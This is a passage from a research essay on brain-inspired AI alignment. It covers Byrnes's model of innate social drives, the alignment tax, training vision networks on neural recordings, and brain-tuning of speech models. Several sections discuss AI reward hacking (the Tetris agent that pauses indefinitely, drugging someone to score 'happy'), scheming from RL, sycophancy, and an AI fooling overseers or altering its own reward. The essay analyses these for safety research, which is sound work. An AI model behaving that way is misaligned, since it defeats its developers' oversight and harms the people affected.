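All the weights start at zero, and the child sees two scenes many times. In the first, the friend falls over in the playground and cries, so all four concepts are active and s is 1. In the second, the friend plays there happily, so only "my friend" and "playground" are active and s is 0. The weights settle at 0.5 for "hurt", 0.5 for "crying" and zero for the other two.

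The child hears that the friend has broken an arm. Nobody is crying, so the innate detector doesn't respond. But "my friend" and "hurt" are both active, which gives a prediction of 0.5. The steering subsystem receives this prediction and sends a real punishment signal at half strength, so the thought makes the child feel bad. Byrnes describes this in *Social drives 1* (2025) as generalisation upstream of the reward signal.

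This works only if the steering subsystem accepts the prediction when the innate cue is missing. If it treated the missing cue as proof that nothing was wrong, s would be 0 each time the child heard bad news. The weights would then shift until the child no longer reacted to an injury out of earshot. In Byrnes's example, the genome can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that someone merely has reason to believe is nearby. Without upstream generalisation, closing one's eyes would be as good as escaping. For a similar reason, he doubts that self-other overlap in the brain produces lasting sympathy by default.

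### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem accounts for much of human social motivation. He thinks its effect depends on whether your brain currently classes someone as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
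| Friend | Sympathy reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: it feels good when they think well of one, and bad when they don't |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: picking a fight feels good |

The reaction is also stronger when the other person seems more important, which Byrnes ties to bodily arousal. In the simplest version, the reward is a friend-or-enemy value between −1 and 1, multiplied by an arousal value between 0 and 1 and by a value for the feeling that the brain attributes to the other person. If the child attributes −0.5 to the friend with the broken arm, the reward at full arousal is −0.5, and the child wants to help. For a classmate who seems friendly but unimportant, with arousal at 0.2, the reward is −0.1. For an enemy at full arousal it is +0.5, so knowing that someone is in pain does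 not by itself determine what a person will want to do about it.

Byrnes thinks approval reward also makes people seek credit, follow norms and take pride in their virtues, because just imagining the approval of people they admire is rewarding. He guesses that someone might imagine such approval 10,000 times a day. That reward would help explain why people are often honest when nobody is watching.

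AI developers usually reward only what they can observe. Byrnes calls such reward functions "behaviourist" and argues that they cannot distinguish "don't lie" from "don't get caught lying". Human reward circuits also respond to thoughts, and he expects a kind AI system would need a reward function that does the same.

Even an exact copy of these drives would have faults. Sympathy reward makes it unpleasant to notice suffering, so a person can get relief by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that the sufferer is an enemy. It can also lead someone to make people feel better against their wishes, and Byrnes gives lobotomies as a historical example. Approval reward usually restrains that impulse, but it also encourages flattery and lying, so it might make an AI system more sycophantic. Byrnes has strong doubts about whether approval reward would work in a powerful AI system, which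 might find ways to fool people or alter its own reward.

His theory is also still changing. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it because his later work on social drives had replaced most of it.

### Why capability could arrive first

In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes warns that an AI system with the brain's learning algorithm but without its social drives would be extremely capable and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He argues that a language model becomes competent by learning to predict what people write and then outputting its predictions, which turns observations of people directly into behaviour. Most people in its training text don't treat someone kindly and then betray them, and the model picks up that pattern along with their skills.

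A brain can learn what others want without coming to want it too. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns what he wants and what happens to people in the queue, but this doesn't make her want to join unless she already likes ice cream or wants to fit in. Likewise, a hunter can understand what an animal wants and still shoot it.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger drew a related distinction in a comment on Berg's *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021). He wrote that any system that predicts people well will probably acquire theory of mind "for free", but not affective empathy, which means feeling what someone else feels, because accurate prediction doesn't require it. On that view, developers would have to add affective empathy deliberately.

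Byrnes strengthened the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). An AI system that invents new sciences or runs innovative companies for years needs a way to find the rare actions that succeed. Byrnes thinks only two methods work in practice, imitating people and searching for whatever actions achieve the system's goal. He argues that imitation cannot go far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligent system would have to rely on search. But search exploits anything the goal leaves out. For example, if the goal is to make a person happy, forcibly drugging them may score well.

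The warning assumes that developers will build a powerful search process before they know what reward to give it, not that intelligence is naturally cruel. Byrnes suspects that the genome produces compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. A laboratory could make enormous profits from the learning algorithm without them, by using any crude reward that made the system productive.

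### How the same safeguard can have opposite taxes

Until someone works out the drives, Byrnes expects "a high alignment tax". One safeguard from RLHF shows why the tax could be much higher for a brain-like system than for a language model. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, so training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

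Here r is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the pretrained model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' outputs differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, a language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward and produce nonsense. Staying close to π₀ protects both capability and good behaviour, because the pretrained model is already competent and mostly decent. An imaginary opponent in Byrnes's post calls the penalty an "alignment subsidy".

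A brain-like system would start with no skills, so RL would have to build all of its competent behaviour. A strong penalty for departing from the initial policy, π₀, would keep the system harmless only by preventing it from learning anything useful. A method that has a negative alignment tax in language models could therefore have close to the maximum tax in a brain-like system.

Supervision by other AI systems may also take a lot of compute. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months planning a company and has learned a great deal. A weaker, trusted AI could not judge one of its decisions without learning the same things. Checking 0.1% of the decisions might therefore take almost as much work as redoing the project. Leike measures the alignment tax in extra compute, so this would be a tax of about 100%, or more if the supervisor were less efficient.

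These costs would fall if researchers learned how to write the right reward function. Byrnes is more optimistic about this than some who share his fears, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. Evolution could influence human behaviour only through the drives that guide what each person learns, but programmers could write an AI system's drives directly. The finished reward function might add little to the cost of running the system, even if discovering it took years.

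### What critics dispute

Byrnes's warning depends on a sharp contrast between imitation and RL. He says that imitation is 99% of the explanation for a language model's competent behaviour, and illustrates this with partly invented figures. A model with random weights might solve a hard mathematical proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with a probability of 0.1%, and the same model after further training with a probability of 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and the later training about 8, so imitation's share is 95%. But many of the 156 bits come from learning to write readable mathematics at all. The later training still matters to anyone who needs the proof, because it raises the chance of success from one in a thousand to almost one in three.

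A commenter on the February 2026 post pointed out that developers now use more and more RL on language models. Because these models start from human text, they might keep human-like goals as they get better at pursuing them. The commenter also asked why a good enough imitation of people wouldn't include their ability to invent things.

Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humanity has made, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks only success in achieving goals could guide those decisions, and that centuries of such selection would dilute what the models had absorbed from human text. But this argument is about the distant future and has less bearing on models that still depend heavily on pretraining.

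Byrnes thinks his warning also applies to current models. Developers now train them with RL on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. He suggests that this training may make models more competent but also more prone to scheming, and he is unsure whether it can ever add competence without adding some scheming. The more a language model's abilities come from this training, the more his warning applies to it.

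Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose view Byrnes had summarised, expects a more gradual change. He thinks early brain-like systems would be worse than later ones and would probably use language models as components, and that RLHF, interpretability and control (measures that limit the harm an untrusted system can do) would carry over to them. If he is right, developers would have time to see the failures Byrnes predicts and tools to deal with them. Byrnes's best evidence comes from RL agents of the 2010s, such as one that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. These agents show that search exploits a badly written reward, but they were far too simple to show whether a system that understood its designers would plot against them.

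### Whether social drives could make an AI more capable

Even if researchers fully understood the drives, a developer would still want to know whether adding them made a system more capable. Byrnes thinks a perfect planner would gain nothing from them, because it could be likeable exactly when that served its goals. He suggests that people have an innate desire for approval because they are imperfect planners, and the drive leads them to benefits they would otherwise forget to pursue. Similarly, people who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know about the long-term harm.

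This gives AE Studio's hypothesis some support that Byrnes's warning doesn't remove. Imagine 100 situations in which an AI agent can be honest or not. Honesty gains it 1 point in 90 of them and costs it 1 point in the other 10. An agent with a drive to be honest scores 80. A calculating agent is honest only when it judges that honesty will pay, and its score depends on how often it judges correctly:

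| Calculating agent's accuracy | Its score | Score with a drive to be honest | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 80 | −14% |
| 90% | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| 100% | 90 | 80 | +11% |

The drive helps the weaker planner but hinders the stronger one. If real social drives work this way, a brain-inspired method could have a negative alignment tax in today's systems and a positive one in later ones. Byrnes doesn't expect advanced AI to need help from such drives.

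The safety benefit might not last either. In the discussion of Berg's post, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner suggested that human limitations may help shape human morality, so the same brain design with ten times the resources might not be trustworthy. Byrnes answered that he saw no obvious reason why a better memory or more time to think would corrupt someone's motives. Neither had any evidence from such minds.

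### Whether people learn their values or inherit them

Beren Millidge, one of the few other researchers who connect this picture of the brain with AI alignment, gives learning a much larger role. Like the commenter who recommended synthetic datasets to AE Studio, he thinks people get most of their values from general learning mechanisms. If so, even a complete map of the hypothalamus would explain only a small part of human morality.

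One general mechanism is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before a reward. A baby might learn to value a smile because smiles come before food and comfort. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explores this process and social learning as possible sources of what people find rewarding. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this helped norms spread. That history fits both theories, since approval could have this effect whether people are born wanting it or learn to want it.

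Byrnes's main objection is that learned desires fade when they stop predicting reward. By that reasoning, someone who valued approval only as a route to food should lose interest in it once she could feed herself. He also mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only made them better at faking it, but his source is an anecdote in a popular book. A stronger test would compare people or animals with similar upbringings but measurable differences in the circuits Byrnes describes.

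In 2025, Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead took a different approach, starting from taxis, one of the simplest kinds of goal-directed behaviour. Taxis is movement towards or away from a stimulus, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar. Their affective-taxis hypothesis treats goals and values as a form of this navigation, guided by good and bad feelings. They proposed a computational model and compared it with evidence from a simple laboratory animal. The advantage of this approach is that biologists can study the whole system in such an animal. But a correct model of how an animal pursues what is good for itself would still not explain why some animals care about others.

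### What researchers have measured, and what could test the model

The case for mapping the steering subsystem doesn't depend on every detail of Byrnes's theory. The Asterisk essay divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two. They may have more to learn from the brain about training signals. The roadmap's proposal to infer the brain's loss functions (the quantities that the brain learns to reduce) has the same aim.

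In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if these areas had evolved detailed built-in instructions while the cortex relied on learning. But the variety of cells could serve other purposes, such as controlling temperature and hormones, so it doesn't show that these areas train the rest of the brain.

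Experiments on particular circuits provide more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic neurons in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after a reunion. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different hypothalamic circuit that helps control mating. Both results support the idea of innate social drives, but neither shows an innate concern for a companion's welfare.

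Byrnes's theory needs rewards that depend on learned information and many separate teaching signals. Experiments provide evidence of the first in songbirds and the second in fruit flies, but they did not test for a link to concern for others. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the song it learned from a tutor, so the brain must compute part of its reward from a memory. These error signals are weaker when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 types of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre.

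In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model of how an infant could learn more abstract concepts from a simple innate cue. The infant starts with an innate ability to detect when one thing sets another in motion. It uses this to learn what hands look like, then uses hands and faces to work out where people are looking. The model is a useful precedent for Thought Assessors, although the concepts it produces are perceptual and it doesn't attach motives to them.

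The sympathy circuit remains a hypothesis. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has identified the neurons that would class someone as a friend or an enemy. He suspects that they are among the hundreds of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. Nobody has built the AI he proposes, apart from toy agents with simple forms of empathy, and the design lacks a full specification of the reward. Nobody can yet calculate its alignment tax, because that would require a working system to compare with a matched baseline.

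Better brain maps could test parts of the theory. The Asterisk essay suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. If Byrnes is right, maps of cell types should show important differences in the hypothalamus and brainstem, even where the cortex is similar. A connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, should show many separate loops between those areas and the predictors in the striatum. Scientists already have a complete connectome for the fruit fly, but according to the essay, a serious effort to test the theory would probably require brain-mapping megaprojects and more than a few years.

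A connectome could not show what the loops do, so researchers would also have to record from them as an animal learned. A Thought Assessor for distress should at first respond only when a companion shows pain. With experience, it should also respond to signs that the companion is about to be hurt, before the innate signal arrives. Switching off the proposed "friend" neurons should weaken the animal's efforts to help, but not its ability to predict what the companion will do. If switching them off impaired both, concern and social understanding would be harder to separate than Byrnes believes, and AE Studio's hope of getting safety and capability from the same mechanism would look more plausible.

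## Vision networks trained on neural recordings

Nobody has built an AI system with the brain's social drives, but several laboratories have trained image classifiers to represent pictures more as an animal's visual cortex does. They wanted to make the classifiers less prone to errors when images are altered. Someone who can inspect a network's weights can make it classify a photograph of a cat as a sleeping bag by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Noise and blur also cause many more errors in networks than in people.

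These experiments can help test for an alignment tax because each can measure both capability (accuracy on unaltered, or "clean", images) and one kind of safety (accuracy on altered images).

### How a recording becomes a training signal

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while recording from about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first stage of vision in the cortex. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the neurons' responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a network to classify images and, at the same time, to reproduce those similarities. This is neural regularisation, and its loss (the quantity that training reduces) has two parts:

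$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{similarity}}$$

$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij})\right]^2$$

The task loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels. S is the similarity of images i and j in the network or the mouse, and α sets the weight given to the mouse data. Arctanh stretches the ends of the similarity scale, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 matters more than that between 0 and 0.05.

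Suppose two photographs have a similarity of 0.6 in the mouse's neural responses and 0.2 in the network. The squared difference, taken after applying arctanh to both values, is 0.24. With α at 20, as in the main experiments, the pair adds 4.8 to the loss. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a task loss of about 2.3, so at this setting a poor match with the mouse can add more to the loss than poor classification does.

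A network trained only on labels can use any feature that separates the classes, including faint textures that an attacker can easily change. If a mouse's neurons mostly ignore those textures, a network trained to match the similarities between the neurons' responses should depend less on the textures. But the mice saw only clean photographs, so the training doesn't directly teach the network to ignore alterations. Li and colleagues didn't know which aspects of the neural responses helped. Five years later, Mineault and colleagues wrote in their roadmap that there was still no theory of why such networks are robust.

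### What the networks gained and lost

Li and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With the heaviest noise, the regularised network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the ordinary one. The median pixel change an attacker needed to alter the network's answer rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly.

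In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded from 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed 24,075 images. They trained a version of VGG-19 to predict each neuron's response and, at the same time, to classify small greyscale photographs into 200 classes. They tested it on 14 kinds of image corruption not used in training, and divided its accuracy on each by that of an ordinary network. This ratio averaged 118%, so if the ordinary network classified 20% of corrupted images correctly, the new one would classify about 24% correctly. The new network did better on nine of the 14 corruptions, but not on the group that imitates weather.

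Both experiments used V1, which mostly responds to edges and simple patterns. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues instead used inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of vision that represents whole objects. In the comparison the roadmap reports, they trained CORnet-S, whose layers correspond to stages of the primate visual system, to keep recognising objects while matching the responses of 188 macaque neurons to 2,880 images. Accuracy under attack rose by 13 to 21 points on the kind of images the monkeys had seen, and by 10 to 11 points on photographs from a different collection.

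An earlier project built V1 into the network rather than training on recordings. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first layers of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1, which they called the VOneBlock. An image passes through it in three steps:

1. A bank of 512 filters looks for striped patterns of different widths and orientations. The researchers drew the filters' settings from published measurements of monkey neurons.
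2. Half the filters act as "simple cells", which pass on only positive responses. The other half act as "complex cells", which combine two versions of a pattern, a quarter of a cycle apart, so that the response doesn't depend on exactly where the light and dark stripes fall.
3. Random noise changes each response. Its variance equals the response itself, which roughly matches real neurons.

In the 25-millisecond window that the researchers chose, an average V1 neuron fires 0.324 times in response to an image. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the signal. The rest of the network learns to classify images from these noisy responses. The version built on ResNet50, a 50-layer network, is called VOneResNet50.

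The table applies the tax formula to clean accuracy. The measures of robustness differ too much to compare between rows.

| Experiment | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robustness, before → after | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, mouse V1 | slightly lower | median alteration needed: 0.0025 → 0.0034 | small, positive |
| Dapello and colleagues, VOneResNet50 | 75.6% → 71.7% | accuracy under attack: 16.4% → 51.1% | +5.2% |
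| Safarani and colleagues, macaque V1 | 49.26% → 46.28% | corruption score: 100% → 118% | +6.0% |
| Dapello and colleagues, macaque IT | roughly preserved | accuracy under attack: up 10 to 21 points | near zero |

All four methods made networks more robust, but none clearly made them better at classifying clean images. Counting training time also makes the alignment tax somewhat larger. Li and colleagues' method roughly doubled training time, because the network had to process as many image pairs from the mouse experiment as labelled pictures. An ordinary network with twice the training, or a larger one, might have outperformed it by more on clean images.

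### How much of the gain came from the brain

Any second training task might make a network more robust by stopping it from fitting the labels too closely. Li and colleagues checked this by shuffling the mouse similarities, so that each pair of photographs had some other pair's value. The median alteration needed to fool the network was 0.0025 without mouse data, 0.0030 with the shuffled data and 0.0034 with the real data. The shuffled data produced more than half of the improvement, even though they contained no useful information about what the mice saw. The real data had a clearer advantage over the shuffled data against random noise.

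In the macaque V1 experiment, shuffling the responses removed the benefit entirely. The network trained on shuffled responses had a corruption score of 98% and a clean accuracy of only 44.70%. The network trained on real responses did better on both clean and corrupted images, which would be a tax of −3.5% relative to the shuffled network. The shuffled network is the right matched baseline for testing whether the recordings contain useful information, and they do. But a developer deciding whether to use recordings at all would compare the network trained on real responses with one that had no second task, and would find a tax of 6%.

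Safarani and colleagues also built a network they called the Oracle. They trained its lower layers to handle corrupted images, froze those layers and retrained the rest on clean images. Its clean accuracy was 52.25%, a tax of −6.1% relative to the ordinary network. So the negative tax in this study came from ordinary data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), not from the monkey data. The comparison favours the Oracle because it was trained on the corruptions used in the test. The researchers point out that no developer can anticipate every corruption, and the network trained on monkey data often came close to the Oracle's robustness without training on the test corruptions.

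Most of the VOneBlock's resistance to attack comes from its noise. When Dapello and colleagues retrained VOneResNet50 without the noise, average accuracy over six attacks fell by about 31 points, almost as much as the gain over ResNet50, while accuracy on clean images rose. The parts of the block interact, so their contributions don't add up exactly. In another version, they kept the noise but drew the filters' settings uniformly from the possible range instead of using the monkey measurements. This changed average accuracy under attack by less than half a point and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by about one point.

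Adding noise to a network doesn't require a theory of the brain, so this is weak evidence that copying V1 in detail protects against attack. The evidence for copying the details is stronger for corrupted images. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared filters based on measurements of monkeys with filters whose settings were evenly sampled, and found that the biological settings made a network noticeably more robust to corruption. However, VOneResNet50's original gain on corrupted images was small, from 38.8% to 40.0% accuracy on average. It did better with noisy and pixelated images but much worse in fog, where its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 30.1%.

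Noise can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Attackers usually find an alteration by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the network's error, and noise makes the gradient unreliable. Dapello and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over many random draws before each step of the attack. With 128 draws, VOneResNet50's accuracy under one of the harder attacks fell from 29% to 26%, still far above ResNet50's 0.8%. The reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, still had some concerns about how the researchers had assessed robustness.

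*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the front end with a model of the stages between the eye and the cortex. One version of the network scored 9.3% higher than its base network on a combined test of robustness. *Beyond topography* (2025) instead copies the cortex's layout, in which neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things, and also reports better robustness. Neither method needs new recordings for each network, so both are easier to try than neural regularisation.

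### Adversarial training as the baseline

A developer who wants a robust classifier already has a standard method. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that have been altered to fool it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each image x with label y, an attack searches for the alteration δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the network's error. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the altered image. Both steps repeat throughout training as the network changes. The method takes a lot of compute, because finding each alteration requires many passes through the network, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

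Adversarial training did far better than training with mouse data on the measure it was designed to improve. Li and colleagues report a median alteration of 0.029 for the best adversarially trained network, more than eight times the 0.0034 for their own. They argue that adversarial training does worse against kinds of attack it didn't cover, whereas their method wasn't aimed at any particular attack.

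The baseline has also improved since 2019. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against alterations of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. One entry near the top, trained with an additional 50 million synthetic images, classifies 93.27% of clean images correctly and 71.07% under attack. An attacker can fool the mouse-regularised network on half of its images with alterations about a ninth of the RobustBench limit. The attacks in the macaque IT experiment were smaller still, and the weakest had a limit of 0.001, about a quarter of the difference between two neighbouring shades of grey in an ordinary digital image.

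VOneResNet50 does best against this baseline. Dapello and colleagues compared it with a ResNet50 adversarially trained with a limit of 4/255. The two were about equally accurate under attack, at 51% and 52%, but VOneResNet50 was more accurate on clean images (72% to 62%) and corrupted images (40% to 32%). A developer who needed a robust network would have given up much less capability by choosing the brain-inspired one.

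That result depends on the strength of the attacks. Those in the comparison went no higher than 1/255, but the adversarially trained network had been trained to resist alterations four times as large. Training it for weaker attacks would probably have reduced its clean accuracy less. The researchers reasonably chose this version because it had the best combined score for attacks and corruptions, but settling the question would require a comparison at the same strength and with the same compute.

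### Representation matching in simulation

Mineault and colleagues complain that most papers in this field compare brain-trained networks only with undefended ones. Because recordings are scarce, they used simulations to find out how well training a network to match a brain might work under better conditions. They used an artificial network that was already robust in place of the brain, which let them generate as much "neural" data as they wanted.

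The experiment used MNIST-1D, a set of simple signals that a program can produce in any quantity. A small network, the teacher, received adversarial training on a large amount of data, and student networks then trained on smaller amounts. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels. Others also had to match the similarities between the teacher's internal responses, much as Li and colleagues' network had to match those of a mouse. These students saw only clean examples.

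With the smallest dataset and attacks of up to 0.16, accuracy was as follows:

| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and representation matching | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |
| Adversarial training and representation matching | up to 1 point higher than adversarial training alone |

Representation matching provided a gain of 17 points, compared with 23 for adversarial training. It also raised clean accuracy at every dataset size, so it had a negative alignment tax relative to a student trained only on labels.

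That is the most encouraging result for AE Studio's hypothesis in this line of work, but it doesn't account for the resources used to train the teacher. The teacher had learned from far more data than the student, and matching its responses passed on some of what it had learned. A real brain has already learned through evolution and experience, so the developer pays for recordings instead of for that learning. A fair comparison would let the developer spend the same amount on more examples or more training for the ordinary student.

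The last row shows that matching adds little for a developer who already uses adversarial training. Robustness improves slowly as adversarial training grows, and Mineault and colleagues estimate that gaining one percentage point this way takes about twice the compute. Saving half the compute on a large training run would be valuable, but the estimate comes from research on much larger image classifiers, and nobody has shown that representation matching would still add a point there.

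Real recordings would also be noisy. When the researchers repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10, matching the teacher again helped, but the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's responses. A student that has to match random fluctuations learns similarities that have nothing to do with the images.

The animal experiments had the same problem. Li and colleagues found that raw mouse recordings didn't produce the same boost in robustness, so they had to train a separate network to predict the neurons' responses and use its predictions instead. Similarities from a single viewing correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over repeated viewings, compared with 0.73 for similarities from the predictive network. Safarani and colleagues also got better results from predicted macaque responses, which gave a corruption score of 118%, compared with 109% for raw ones.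 They think it also helped that the predictions covered the same pictures as the classification task.

Better predictive models, or "digital twins" of neurons, could reduce this problem. Drawing on ten earlier studies, Mineault and colleagues estimate that explaining 80% of the predictable variation in a neuron's responses would take about three hours of recording in macaque V1, eight in mouse V1 and 26 in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area. Researchers can shorten this by pooling data from several animals. After training on eight mice, a model given 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse did as well as one trained only on 76 minutes from that mouse. But these estimates assume that new images resemble the training images. A digital twin might predict responses to ordinary photographs well and still fail on images altered to fool a network, where the brain's robustness matters most.

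Mineault and colleagues conclude that brain data has only a narrow path to improving robustness directly. They are more hopeful that a better understanding of how the brain achieves robustness would inspire new algorithms. They also suggest recording how animals' neurons respond to adversarial images, since responses to clean images show only part of what a network would need to copy.

### Whether robust networks resemble brains

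*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), by Guo and colleagues, raised doubts about training networks on neural recordings. It describes a way to design images that disturb neurons in a monkey's IT cortex. Individual neurons were about as easy to disturb as the units of adversarially trained networks. If so, copying those neurons more accurately wouldn't make the best networks more robust. *A comment on Guo et al* (2022) accepts that the main experiment is informative but disputes the interpretation, because a monkey recognises an object from the activity of many neurons together, so its perception may be more stable than the response of any single neuron.

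*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary networks were. If robustness came from representing images as the brain does, making networks robust through adversarial training might also have made them more brain-like. The study measured similarity by decoding one decision from a network's activity and another from a monkey's, then correlating the two across the same images. The robust networks had become much less similar to ordinary networks, so adversarial training had changed their representations a great deal without making them more like the monkeys'.

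*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak relationship across 118 vision models between robustness and average similarity to brains and human behaviour. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better than this average did, particularly tests of whether a model relies on texture or shape. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the related point that a network can resist attacks without sorting images as people do.

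These results weaken the argument that robustness and brain similarity are aspects of a single property, and they suggest that a high average brain-similarity score is a poor guide to which network is safe. They are still consistent with the experiments in which training on recordings improved robustness, because there may be several ways to build a robust network, only some of them brain-like. If a few features, such as reliance on shape, account for most of the robustness, a developer could train for those directly.

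### Judgements instead of recordings

Other researchers have used people's judgements of how similar things are. In a common task, people view three pictures and choose the odd one out. If most people shown a cat, a dog and a lorry pick the lorry, then they consider the cat and the dog the most similar pair. Researchers can train a network to predict these choices from its own similarities, s:

$$P(\text{lorry is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{cat,dog}}}}{e^{s_{\text{cat,dog}}} + e^{s_{\text{cat,lorry}}} + e^{s_{\text{dog,lorry}}}}$$

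If the network gives the cat and the dog a similarity of 2 and the other pairs 0.5, it predicts that 69% of people will choose the lorry. Training raises that probability if people choose the lorry more often.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 existing vision models with human judgements. The most human-like models were more robust to naturally occurring difficult images and to changes in the type of image. Both the most and the least human-like models were better at learning a new category from a few examples than the models in between, so resembling people seems to be only one way to learn efficiently. Because the study compared finished models, it can't show that the resemblance caused the robustness.

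Training on the judgements is a stronger test, and whether the same human data produces a positive or a negative tax can depend on the training method. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2023 that simply pushing a network's representations towards human judgements disrupted the fine distinctions between similar images and made the network worse at other tasks. When they changed only the broad arrangement of categories and preserved the fine distinctions, the network became better at learning from few examples and at detecting unusual images.

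Their 2025 paper, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, applied the idea to large pretrained vision models. They trained a teacher model to imitate human judgements, used it to label many more images, and trained other models on those labels. The resulting models agreed better with people, including about which comparisons were difficult. They also generalised better on a range of standard tasks and were more robust to unfamiliar kinds of images.

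This is better evidence for a negative tax than any of the experiments with recordings, because usefulness and robustness improved together in modern models. It comes from psychology rather than brain measurements, and it supports the roadmap's suggestion that recordings are worth collecting only when behaviour doesn't already provide the information. The gains are mostly in generalisation, which a developer would count as capability. Whether they make a system safer depends on how it uses its better understanding of the world.

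### From altered images to the behaviour of an agent

An agent that acts on what it sees needs robust vision to be safe. A delivery robot that mistakes a child for empty pavement is dangerous whatever its goals are. But accurate vision is equally useful for any goal. More robust vision would also help a weapon identify its targets, and it would not stop an agent from lying about what it saw.

Robustness is more closely connected to alignment when the network scores another model's answers, as in RLHF. Training can lead to answers that the scoring model overrates, much as an attack can produce alterations that fool a classifier. A scoring model that was harder to fool would give the agent fewer opportunities to earn reward for bad behaviour. Byrnes's worry that a powerful search will exploit whatever its reward leaves out is partly about this kind of robustness.

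However, an agent looking for reward can go beyond changes too small to see, by writing a completely different answer or taking an action that nobody considered when the judge was trained. Even among images, protection against one kind of change often doesn't protect against another. The adversarially trained ResNet50 classified only 8.4% of foggy pictures correctly, compared with 43.6% for the ordinary network, and training on monkey recordings gave no benefit in simulated weather. There is little reason to expect robustness to altered pixels to extend to misleading arguments when it doesn't extend to fog.

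## Language and speech models trained on brain recordings

An AI system might learn more about human values from brain recordings of people following a story than from those of animals looking at photographs. The brain's language areas respond to what words mean as well as how they sound, and stories are full of promises, lies and people hurting one another. If a language model picked up some of this content from the recordings, its behavior could change as well as its understanding, though researchers have so far mostly measured understanding.

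### How brain-tuning works

In brain-tuning, researchers play the same story to a person in a scanner and to a model, then train the model to predict the scans. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used functional MRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from a podcast. The scanner took an image about every two seconds. Each image is made up of voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, and the researchers kept the 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person with the least noise. Training repeats four steps:

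1. The model receives 16 seconds of audio and produces a list of numbers for each short piece of sound.
2. A "prediction head" averages these lists and multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, which gives a predicted response for every voxel.
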